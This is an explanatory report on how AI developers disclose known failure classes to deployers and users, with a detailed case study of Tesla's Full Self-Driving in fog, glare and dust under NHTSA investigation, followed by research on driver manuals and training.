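# Disclosing known failure classes of AI systems so that deployers can act on them

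## What a known failure class is and when telling people about it helps

A failure class of an AI system is a describable group of inputs or settings in which the system makes errors much more often than it does overall. For example, fog is a failure class for cars that steer by camera, and dark skin is one for several programs that classify photographs of skin lesions. The developer (EU law says "provider") is the organisation that builds a system and writes its documentation. It learns of some failure classes during testing and of others from complaints after release. It can then tell the deployer, the organisation or person who puts the system to use, such as a hospital or a car owner. It can also tell the end user, who decides case by case whether to rely on the output. A car owner who drives the car is both deployer and end user.

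Disclosing known failure classes is meant to reduce over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and one could have known or done better. Whether disclosure achieves this depends on what the developer knows, what else the developer could have done about the fault, and what the reader can do with the information.

### An example with woodpeckers

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked people to name the birds in 30 photographs with the help of an AI. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set how often it was right. It was right on 19 of 20 photographs drawn from the whole collection (95%), two of five photographs of cactus wrens and house wrens (40%), and one of five photographs of red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers (20%). The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate,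 but it was right on only 73% of these 30 photographs, and anyone who relied on the 90% figure and accepted its answers on the woodpeckers would have been wrong on four of the five.

This case fits the formal definition of a systematic failure in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which is an error rate far higher among items with some attribute than among items without it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, add two measures of whether a class is worth telling people about. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within the class. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the class divided by the number of right ones. The AI made eight errors on the 30 photographs. It got four woodpeckers wrong and one right, so the woodpecker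 class has a coverage of 50% and an error ratio of 4.

Coverage depends on how common the class is. If only 20 photographs in 1,000 show these woodpeckers and the AI is 95% accurate on the rest, it makes 16 errors on woodpeckers and 49 elsewhere. Coverage drops to about 25%, but the error ratio is still 4. Overall accuracy is 93.5%, which shows that a severe failure class can have little effect on an average.

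The single mistake among the 20 ordinary photographs, by contrast, may be random error that no description would have picked out beforehand. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) separates random error from systematic failure by checking whether the failed items resemble one another and whether the model gives them the same wrong label. A developer can disclose the rate of random error but little else about it. Many of a good model's errors may be scattered in this way. When Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems into 49 skills, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o was wrong at least a third of the time on only one skill. That skill accounted for 11.2% of its errors, so a user who avoided it would still have met nearly nine tenths of the errors.

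A developer also cannot disclose a fault that nobody has found. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) compare searching for faults to counting animal species and estimating how likely the next animal sighted is to belong to a new species. The classic estimate divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of sightings. If 1,000 test sessions turn up 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 1.2%. Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper limit that a developer can recheck after every session, stopping when it is low enough. The limit bounds how often unseen failures will occur but does not identify them.

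"Known" here means known to the developer. Some researchers use the word to describe the model's own confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) defines an "unknown unknown" as an error made with high confidence, such as labelling a white dog as a cat. A developer may know about a failure class in which its system is confidently wrong. Users most need to be told about these failures, because a confidence score beside the answer would only reassure them.

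### Fix, block or tell

A known failure class in a neural network can be hard to fix without causing other failures. In ordinary software, a programmer can find the faulty line and rewrite it, but a neural network's behaviour comes from many numerical weights acting together, so a change meant to correct its answers about woodpeckers may also alter its answers about owls. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners described fixing one problem and then seeing unrelated ones appear, and another study in which practitioners put off updates because they feared this would happen.

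A trial at Fujitsu illustrates the trade-off between repairing wrong answers and breaking correct ones. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) took a network that sorted car images into seven types and tried to repair its errors on one difficult group at a time, such as partly hidden cars. They adjusted only the weights that mattered to the failed images and not to the correct ones, and ran each of 66 settings ten times. The more heavily they penalised breaking a correct answer, the fewer wrong answers they repaired. When they tried to rule out any breakage on both training and test images, they were left with very few repairs, sometimes one or none. The trial tested one repair method on one company's set of some 10,000 images, so the exact numbers will not carry over.

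Replacing the whole model has a similar drawback. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared six pairs of older and newer open language models, all small by current standards. Every update raised average accuracy but also turned some right answers wrong. For example, one older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the newer version named the howler monkey.

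Retraining a model on a failure class requires examples of it, which may be scarce for the same reason that the model is weak there. Cabrera and colleagues mention unusual accents and photographs from around the world as examples. Other failures come from a system's design. Merlin, a free Cornell University phone app that identifies birds by their songs, has trouble telling the Philadelphia vireo from the more common red-eyed vireo. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* explains that the app analyses sound in three-second pieces, but the two songs differ in a cadence that takes longer than that to hear. Merlin's project manager said the team could investigate giving the app a longer memory. In June 2026, a birding columnist for the Bangor Daily News still listed the two vireos among the app's difficulties.

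A developer that cannot fix a failure class may be able to block it by having the system detect such cases and then refuse or hand over to a person. *READY or Not* (2026) calls these approaches selective prediction, in which a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest, and learning to defer, in which it chooses between answering and passing the case on. Both need a signal that identifies the bad cases at the moment of use, and that signal can be missing, as with the confidently mislabelled white dog. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the older model. This brought a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points, in only one of the three examples they discuss, because sending requests back also discarded correct answers from the newer model.

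Blocking an unreliable answer also removes the cases where it was right. Reviewers who check sightings for a public database say in eBird's *Merlin Sound ID* that the Merlin app confused the Philadelphia vireo with another vireo so often that it no longer offers the Philadelphia vireo as an answer. Its correct identifications of the species were lost too, although Merlin's project manager told Audubon that birders had probably long overlooked this bird and that the app was helping to correct the record.

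The remaining option is to tell people about the failure. This leaves the fault in place and makes others do the work of avoiding it, and safety rules put it last. Under the medical device standard ISO 14971, as summarised in BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a manufacturer first makes the design safe, then adds protective measures, and only then relies on information for users. If the risk is still too high, the manufacturer can narrow the intended use. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, lists the steps for high-risk systems in the same order: design the risk out as far as is technically feasible, control what is left, and inform and where appropriate train deployers. Developers often reach the last step because repairs break other things and blocks misfire. Cabrera and colleagues also see a use for telling people while a repair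 is under way.

### Where the information appears

Developers mostly disclose failure classes in three kinds of document. A car maker writes the owner's manual for the car's owner or driver, who may leaf through it when the car is delivered or look something up later, but is unlikely to have it open when driving into fog.

In medical device law, labelling means all written matter that accompanies a device, including its instructions, warnings and stated intended use. The manufacturer writes it, and a regulator reviews it for many devices. It is meant for the hospital deciding whether to buy the device and the clinicians who will use it, and they should read it before anyone uses the device on a patient.

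A system card is a report that a developer publishes when releasing an AI system, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. It is longer than a model card, a short structured document on one model's intended use, measured performance and limits. Respondents consulted for *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, disagreed on who should read these cards, naming prospective users, trained experts, regulators and the average person. In practice, a card is useful when a software firm is choosing a model to build on. People who later use that firm's product may never learn that the card exists.

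### Five conditions for a usable disclosure

The five conditions in this table are this report's own, and no law or standard sets them out in this form. The examples use a hypothetical bird identification app with the woodpecker problem.

| A usable disclosure... | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| is specific | "Wrong on four in five photos of red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers" | "Results may be inaccurate" |
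| reaches the decision-maker | A note on the screen beside the suggested name | A paragraph in a technical report that birdwatchers never open |
| can be matched to the case at hand | "Check whenever the app suggests either of these two woodpeckers" | "Less accurate on images unlike the training data" |
| leaves a better option | The bird is still on the tree, and the user has a field guide | The user has one blurred photo and no way to check it |
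| holds for the version in use | The developer repeats the test after each update and dates the note | The figure comes from a model since replaced |

Users can find it hard to tell when a warning applies. The bird identification app Merlin often mistakes a mockingbird for the species it is imitating. A warning that the app "struggles with mockingbirds" is specific and true, but a beginner who sees a different bird's name on the screen has no reason to think of it. To be usable, the warning has to refer to something the user can observe, such as the name on the screen or their location.

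The fourth condition matters because a person can know that an answer is doubtful without being able to improve on it. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may rightly decide not to use a language model for a problem and still be unable to solve it. The fifth condition matters because the wrong answers that Sheng and Lu report all came from newer versions that performed better on average. A list of failure classes therefore needs fresh tests even after an update that clearly improves the model.

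Cabrera and colleagues use "behaviour descriptions" to mean statements that tell users how an AI performs on a named subgroup of cases, and propose that these be actionable, simple and significant. An actionable description helps a person decide whether to override the AI and what to use instead, so this principle covers the conditions on matching and on a better option. A simple description is short and easy to remember, which is in tension with being specific because each added detail makes a warning longer. A significant description covers a failure that is common or has serious consequences. This last principle is for choosing which failure classes to disclose, whereas the five conditions are for judging a disclosure once it exists. The three principles don't cover delivery or version, which were hardly an issue in the experiments because the researchers put each description on the screen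 themselves and the simulated AI never changed.

### General cautions and specific disclosures

Users of Merlin, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's bird identification app, can find both general and specific warnings about its mistakes. eBird's best-practice page has a general one, "Like all birders, Merlin can make mistakes", with advice to verify every suggestion and try to see the bird. The Lab's help pages have a specific one that a traveller can act on before setting out: sound identification covers most birds in the United States, Canada and Europe and the common ones in India and Central and South America, but elsewhere it will miss most nearby birds.

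Reviewers at eBird point out that if the app were 80% accurate, six of every thirty species it suggested would be wrong. A user given only a general caution would have to check all thirty. With the reviewers' list of what the app gets wrong, which includes mimics, some trilling songs and several warblers, the user can check the most likely errors first.

Developers nonetheless have reasons to keep their warnings general. One is liability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, raises the concern that without legal protection, a developer may have strong reasons not to disclose a risk it can't yet fix. A precise warning is also written proof of what the developer knew. Another reason is protecting trade secrets. In interviews for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), firms that sell AI to governments worried that rivals could use public documentation to work out how their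 systems are built. Some of these firms also build on other companies' models and lack the facts they would need to be specific.

Developers can also be unsure how much to disclose. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) reports that developers of generative models said writing about limitations conflicted with marketing, and that most disclosed little. One start-up developer thought measuring bias or false statements was feasible but said the company was putting efficiency first. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart. NTIA observed that differences between published cards make it hard to distinguish obfuscation from things the developer does not know.

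A general caution has merits. It covers failures that testing missed, and it does not go out of date with the next version. It also doesn't help people looking for weaknesses to exploit, which workshop participants saw as a danger of overly detailed disclosure. A specific list may suggest that everything not on it is safe. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, participants relied more on the AI when no description appeared. This helped them only because the AI was 95% accurate in those cases, and it would have hurt them if those cases had included an undiscovered failure class. These are good reasons to print a general caution alongside a specific one. The reasons to print only the general caution are the developer's legal and commercial exposure, or real doubt about whether the failure class exists.

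## Tesla's manual and driving in fog, glare and dust

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's partial driving automation software. It steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises throughout. It relies on cameras, which work badly in fog, glare and airborne dust. Tesla has long known about this failure class and describes part of it in its owner's manual. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has nonetheless identified nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether the cars detect poor visibility and warn drivers in time.

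### Driving by camera alone

According to the page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* in Tesla's manual, cameras on all four sides of the car send images to neural networks on the car's computer. The networks build a model of the surroundings, which the software uses to guide the car. Tesla's cars once had a forward-facing radar as well. Radar measures distance with radio waves, which fog and sunlight barely affect, whereas a camera records only the light that reaches it.

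Tesla began removing the radar in 2021. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*, chief executive Elon Musk argued that ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal and that cameras alone would be safer. Musk conceded to the site's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. The choice of sensors matters for disclosure because the less a car can detect in fog, the more safety depends on warnings to the driver.

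As Tesla moved to cameras alone, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and alert the driver. The car can handle some conditions itself, using wipers in rain, headlights in the dark and exposure compensation in bright light. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), "reduced visibility conditions" means only those the car cannot correct for, such as fog, dust or glare too strong for the camera to adjust to.

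The detector can be wrong. NHTSA asks Tesla for the detector's training images, decision threshold and counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, which suggests that it is a trained classifier. Raising the threshold of such a classifier reduces false alarms but increases misses. FSD therefore has another failure class, in which conditions degrade the camera's view without triggering the detector and the car gives no warning.

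### The text of the manual

In April 2026, Tesla's US-English manual for the Model S had two sentences on visibility under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*. Tesla called visibility critical for FSD and warned that low light or poor weather "can significantly degrade performance". Its examples of poor weather were rain, snow, direct sun, fog and "etc." Airborne dust, which features in NHTSA's investigation, was not named and was covered only by the "etc."

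These sentences follow a list of ten other situations where the driver may need to step in, including construction zones, multi-lane turns and debris on the road. Tesla adds that the list is "only a fraction of the possible scenarios" and that the car can suddenly swerve even when conditions appear normal. The company tells drivers to stay fully attentive and makes them responsible for knowing the system's limitations.

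The page gives no error rates, so a driver entering light fog cannot learn from it whether FSD will detect the car ahead a little later than usual or miss it altogether. The page also does not specify a visibility distance below which drivers should switch FSD off, a speed they should keep to, or which conditions set off an alert.

The British edition gives more information about alerts. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* states that the car displays a message if a camera is obstructed or blinded. This may do harm, because a driver who has read it could reasonably take the absence of a message as a sign that the cameras are working. The same page directly instructs drivers not to use the simpler Traffic-Aware Cruise Control when weather such as heavy rain, snow or fog makes a constant speed inappropriate. The US page on FSD contains no comparable instruction about fog.

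Much of the wording dates back to when Tesla's cars had radar, when a Model 3 manual already listed poor visibility and bright light as problems for collision warnings. In July 2023, Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings* (2023) had nearly identical lines for cruise control, and the 2026 British edition still has them with small changes. In the meantime, Tesla had removed a sensor and introduced degradation detection. The warning remained true because it was so general, which also meant that owners could not learn from it what difference these changes had made.

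### Nine crashes

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, under a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system.

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, when it had four reports of crashes involving sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), sent that November, the agency raised the possibility that drivers did not know they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions for FSD. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is built for. Some automated systems will not run outside that domain, but FSD drivers must largely judge for themselves whether conditions are suitable.

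By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In its closing summary for PE24031, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar environments, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

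NHTSA has not published how many seconds the drivers had, but a last-moment alert is of little use. At 65 miles per hour (about 105 km/h), a car covers 29 metres every second. Under firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 60 metres to stop, not counting the distance covered while the driver reacts. An alert one second before impact would come too late for even a driver who reacted instantly to stop the car.

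Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that its update may have affected three of them if the cars had been running it. The claim is cautious, since "affected" could mean an earlier alert or a slower impact. Tesla did not identify any such possible effect on the other six crashes. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3.2 million cars. In the opening summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it extended its concern to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". It also said it would examine six more recent incidents. An Engineering Analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. An earlier one on Tesla's Autopilot, EA22002, was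 followed by recall 23V838.

Nine crashes among millions of cars show how the system can fail, but they are not enough to work out how often it does. Calculating a rate for fog would require the number of miles FSD has driven in fog, which is not public. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model, but those figures would not separate foggy miles from clear ones. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with FSD engaged, so the crash count may be too low.

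### The conditions the system cannot recognise

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Request 7 is about what FSD can and cannot do in reduced visibility, and request 8 is for measurements of its performance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The table compares these two requests with the US manual page.

| What a driver would want to know | In the manual | What NHTSA asked Tesla for |
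|---|---|---|
| Which conditions make FSD worse? | Low light, rain, snow, direct sun, fog, "etc." | The conditions that may reduce its ability to detect and plan a path |
| Will it stay on? | No answer | Conditions it recognises and drives on in, and those in which it hands over, by severity |
| How much warning will I get? | No answer | The time from detecting the condition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement |
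| When will no warning come? | No answer | The conditions the system cannot recognise |
| How far ahead can it detect things? | No answer | Maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare |

Answers to these requests would be far more usable than the manual. If Tesla reported, for example, that FSD detects a stopped car in thick fog at 50 metres, a driver could see that 65 miles per hour is too fast in such fog, because braking from that speed takes 60 metres. If Tesla also reported that the system does not recognise dust clouds on unpaved roads, the driver would know to take over on seeing one, without waiting for an alert.

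Tesla would still need to translate the answers for drivers. NHTSA asks for results by visibility range or fog density, but drivers can't measure fog density. Tesla could express the limit as something a driver can observe, such as how many lane markings are visible ahead, and print the corresponding speed.

Tesla may not know all the conditions the system cannot recognise, because gaps in its crash data would hide some of the detector's misses. It would therefore need to print a partial list alongside its existing general caution.

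### Answers that remain confidential

Tesla's original deadline was 12 August 2026, and failing to respond fully carried penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those on the individual crashes and on the alerts shown to drivers. It did not extend the deadline for request 7 or for the requests about public statements and customers' understanding. By early December 2026, the public record contained no version of Tesla's answers, no recall and no decision to close the case.

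Tesla has kept earlier answers out of public view. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to protect marked material "in perpetuity", including explanations of what FSD can do in reduced visibility. Tesla argued that rivals could use the material to improve their own vehicles and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. A later response had no public version because Tesla had requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

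The argument about rivals is reasonable for training data or the detector's internal design. It is weaker for a list of conditions in which drivers will get no alert, because a competitor could buy a Tesla and test for those conditions, which drivers cannot do safely.

A court made a similar distinction in another dispute over Tesla's safety records, brought by *The Washington Post*. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge accepted that software versions and crash narratives were confidential, but found NHTSA had not shown that releasing data on the operational design domain would cause harm. The ruling does not decide what happens to Tesla's answers in EA26002.

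One of the confidential documents is titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla gave it to NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation, and the agency now wants the related messages and test records. NHTSA writes that the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek guesses from the title that it shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss.

### The chime that drivers switched off

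Until late 2024, FSD warned drivers during a drive when bad weather might degrade it. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla to release FSD v12.5.6.2 this week* quotes the message as "Full Self-Driving may be degraded. Bad weather detected". The accompanying chime repeated so often that many drivers, including the article's author, turned FSD off to stop it.

An owner in Oregon complained in October 2024 that the chime had sounded almost every minute in a slight drizzle, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Owner Criticizes FSD Rain Chime; Fix Coming in Update* (2024). The owner stopped using FSD that morning, although the truck "drove fine". Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's work on Autopilot and AI, promised a fix within a week. NHTSA had opened its investigation nine days before this exchange.

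Not Tesla App's *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed* describes the replacement notice. It identifies the camera with the limited view, shows a small picture from that camera and gives advice on clearing the view. Drivers of some models can swipe the notice away. The new notice is more specific than the old message and gives the driver something to do about a dirty lens. The advice is less useful in fog or against a low sun, because there is nothing on the lens to clean.

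In request 14, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It also asks for any tests of how the change affected safety and drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. This seems to be the same change that followed the owners' complaints, although the agency does not give a version number.

Tesla had a real problem to solve, because drivers learn to ignore a chime that sounds every minute while the car drives normally, and they may then ignore it when the cameras are failing. A driver who turns FSD off also loses whatever help it was giving. But Tesla's manual lists rain among the conditions that can significantly degrade performance, so a driver who responds to the alert by taking over has done what a good disclosure should encourage. Tesla North also found the chime annoying but thought it probably kept drivers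 vigilant.

The complaints and the crashes together suggest that the detector raised too many alarms in drizzle and too few in the glare, fog and dust of the crashes. A higher threshold would have spared the Oregon owner but made misses more likely, while a lower one would have had the opposite effect. Only a detector that separates harmless rain from dangerous loss of vision can reduce both errors. The evidence on the chime's drawbacks comes from a few enthusiasts, so Tesla's own data on how drivers reacted, which Request 14 covers, would be valuable.

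### Public statements about the same conditions

Drivers also learn about FSD from Tesla's advertising and social media. In request 12, NHTSA quotes 15 public statements and asks whether each matches what the system was designed to do and what it has done in tests or on the road. It also asks whether each statement implies more capability than FSD has, and whether Tesla plans to revise it.

Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" in reply to a video of a drive in reduced visibility. In another post, the company wrote that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions".

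These statements do not strictly contradict the manual, since a system can operate in fog and still perform much worse there. But someone deciding whether to leave FSD on would draw opposite conclusions from the two sources. The manual gives a reason to take over in fog, and Musk dismissed that reason when a user raised it.

In May 2024, before it opened the investigation, NHTSA complained in an email that seven posts Tesla had shared or endorsed conflicted with the company's instructions to drivers. The agency later enclosed the email with its first information request. One post, which presented FSD as a way to reduce fatigue, had 50.3 million views, while a YouTube video in which Tesla explained that the car was not autonomous had 212,500. The two sites may count views differently, but the gap is more than two hundredfold, so the post almost certainly reached more people. NHTSA added that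 social media reaches the public sooner than owner's manuals do.

The disagreement continued in 2025, when Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, noted that Tesla's manuals required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention. She asked how the company reconciled this with public statements that an update would reduce the need for driver attention.

In requests 18 and 19, NHTSA asks for all the ways Tesla communicates FSD's limits in reduced visibility before purchase, during ownership and while driving. It also asks how closely customers' expectations match what the system can do, and for any research Tesla has on the question. Such research would be better evidence than the manual's wording, because clear wording doesn't help if owners never read it or believe a social media post instead. A later section covers surveys of drivers, which provide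 evidence from outside Tesla.

### Supervision and updates as Tesla's answer

Tesla's main defence is that it tells drivers to supervise at all times, in the manual, on the car's screen and in its instructional video. Like any general caution, this instruction also covers undiscovered failures, and it does not depend on an alert. A driver who watches the road and slows down in fog should avoid most of the crashes that FSD would otherwise cause.

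A supervising driver has to notice when FSD has failed to detect something, which is difficult. A driver who sees brake lights through haze may not know whether the software is about to slow down or has missed the car ahead, and waiting to find out uses up the time needed to brake. A driver who already knew that FSD often loses track of vehicles in haze would have reason to take over at once. NHTSA also suspects that some drivers in the nine crashes did not realise that the car had entered such conditions or that they were responsible for intervening. A general instruction to pay attention does not correct that misunderstanding.

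Tesla can also point to technical improvements. In April 2025 it told investors that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of vision from glare. Its December 2024 release notes list better camera cleaning and handling of obstructed views. An AI-generated article by a Chinese motoring column, 试驾备忘录 (2026), *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November 2026, adjusts the car's speed control for bad weather.

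Slowing down in fog would be an improvement, because it gives both the software and the driver more time to react. Tesla's claim about glare is harder to accept as stated, because a year later the US manual still named direct sun as a cause of degraded performance. Perhaps the method works only on some cars, the manual is out of date, or "eliminates" was too strong. In request 3, NHTSA asks which hardware and software versions have the feature and what tests support it. The answer would help owners decide whether the manual's warning still applies.

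### The manual judged by the five conditions

The manual does best at leaving drivers a better option and worst at reaching them when they need it.

The manual page is only partly specific. Naming "fog" and "direct sun" is more helpful than just stating that the system makes mistakes, but the page also lists rain, low light, construction zones, merges onto fast roads and sharp curves. A driver who took over for all of these would rarely use FSD, and the page doesn't indicate which matter most. Error rates or detection distances would let drivers rank them.

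Drivers need to notice a warning and to receive it in time to act. They can read the manual on the touchscreen before setting off, but once the car is in fog, only an alert can warn them. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the alert came too late or not at all.

Drivers can match the warning about fog to what they see through the windscreen, although they have to guess how thick is too thick. Glare is harder to judge, because the sun may blind a camera at an angle that hardly bothers the driver, who can also lower a sun visor. Tesla's newer notice shows the picture from the affected camera, which would help if the detector picks up the problem and displays the notice.

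The better option is for the driver to take over and slow down, or to leave the road at a safe place and wait. People see badly in fog too, but they can match their speed to what they can see. Drivers have this option until the last seconds before a collision, which is why advance warning is so valuable.

Tesla's *2025+ Model Y Owner's Manual* states that the touchscreen copy matches the car's configuration and software version, while copies elsewhere may not. This is the right way to deliver the manual because it gives owners the current text, but the text on visibility contains no test date or result for the installed version. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain how it defines "regressions", a measure that appears often in the company's internal documents, and to provide any comparisons of performance between versions. If Tesla has such comparisons for fog and glare, it could add the relevant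 ones to the release notes it already displays after each update.

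## What drivers learn from manuals, training and added warnings

A warning about fog in a car manual can prevent a crash only if drivers read it, remember it and take over in time. Researchers have tested how well manuals and training achieve this, mostly with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead, and lane keeping assist, which steers the car back when it drifts towards the edge of its lane. Much of the evidence on warnings given while driving comes from Autopilot, an older and simpler Tesla system than FSD. Tesla recalled Autopilot in 2023 to strengthen its warnings and controls.

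### Who reads the manual

In a 2018 survey of early buyers of partial driving automation, fewer than half had consulted the manual, although it was the most common source of information. Many had learned by trial and error or had made no effort to learn. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and other surveys for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. The manual may also not reach the driver, since in about two in five vehicles involved in fatal US crashes, the driver was not the registered owner.

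Trial and error is a poor way to learn about rare failures. Greatbatch and colleagues cite a study in which drivers improved over six months of use but still understood their systems less well than people who had received brief formal instruction. In another study, drivers tended to forget limitations of adaptive cruise control that they had been told about but never experienced, so someone who lives where fog is rare could easily forget a warning about it.

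Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the manuals of 12 car makers in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* and found that they also describe the same functions inconsistently. Adaptive cruise control appears as Dynamic Radar Cruise Control, Smart Cruise Control or Distronic Plus. Lane keeping assist appears as LaneSense or, confusingly, as Distronic Plus with Steering Assist. The manuals also gave different speeds for using each function. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between cars, which a manual should report. The naming differences have no such justification, and they make it harder for drivers to apply what they know when they change or rent cars. Manuals often mentioned conditions such as heavy fog, but the researchers wanted more detail on particular situations.

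Drivers' beliefs about their cars also vary by brand. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of partial driving automation in 2022. It found that 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. All three makers tell drivers to supervise, so the instruction alone cannot explain the gap, but differences in design and marketing may.

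### A trial with 36 drivers

Zhang, Guo and colleagues also tested whether better material would help. They recruited 36 middle-aged and older drivers with no experience of either function and gave them half an hour of training, in three groups of 12:

- One group read the relevant parts of owner's manuals.
- Another used a tablet guide that summarised the manuals and showed in words and pictures where the functions fail.
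- The third practised eight difficult situations in a driving simulator, including fog that hides the lane markings and a motorcycle that the cruise control may not detect.

Everyone took a quiz before training and again straight afterwards. Within a week they returned to drive a real car for about 37 minutes, mostly on highways, and then took the quiz a third time.

All three groups learned a good deal. In the researchers' statistical model, estimated scores for middle-aged women who read the manual rose from 64% to 92% on true/false questions and from 17% to 66% on multiple-choice questions. Most of this gain remained at the third quiz. The guide's only statistically significant advantage over the manual was on multiple-choice questions straight after training, where its readers gained 18 percentage points more. By the third quiz the advantage was 14 points and no longer significant. Simulator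 practice did no better than the manual, and it did worse on true/false questions straight after training.

The evidence for the guide's advantage is weak. The p-value was 0.048, meaning a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in 20 if the guide were no better than the manual. The researchers made many comparisons, so one or two such results would be expected by chance. Groups of 12 are also too small to rule out real differences elsewhere, since a simple comparison of two such groups reliably detects only a gap of more than one standard deviation. The study had no untrained group, so part of the improvement may come from having seen the quiz before.

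The large gain among the manual's readers is harder to dismiss. It suggests that a manual can teach people about a system's limits if they spend half an hour reading the right pages, which few owners do.

On the road, the guide's readers switched on lane keeping 1.40 times as often as the manual's readers, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang, Guo and colleagues interpret this as safer and better-informed use, but activation counts are not enough to establish that. A careful driver who switches a function off before every difficult stretch and back on afterwards would have a high count, and so would a driver who tries it everywhere. The researchers did not measure whether drivers took over when a function reached its limits. The drivers also had an experimenter in the car to help them, which owners would not have.

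### Training that drivers will take up

If owners don't read manuals, car makers could teach them in the car instead. Greatbatch and colleagues, most of them at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, first consulted experts and held four focus groups with owners. The owners said they learned mainly in the car, by trial and error or with family and friends, but they rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff.

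The team then asked people to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route using its partial driving automation. They presented the car as a prototype under study and did not tell anyone to use the training materials, so that any interest in training would be more natural. Half of the drivers could watch a video while parked. The other half could play short interactive lessons, which the car offered at preset points along the route. Everyone had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

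More than 80% of the drivers who were offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, a much higher rate than for manuals, and most appeared to pay attention. Drivers were also significantly more likely to report using these lessons than the video or the flip-book. However, people may be more diligent in a borrowed car fitted with cameras than in their own. The researchers also chose a route with light traffic and started each lesson on a stretch they considered safe, whereas a car maker would have to find suitable moments automatically on any road.

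The study measured only whether drivers used the training, not what they learned or whether they drove differently. The 80% figure therefore shows that training offered this way can reach drivers, but it doesn't show that the training makes them safer.

### Knowing a limit and acting on it

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) tested both knowledge and driving in a separate study for the same foundation, *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*. They ran two experiments at Pennsylvania State University with 60 people in each.

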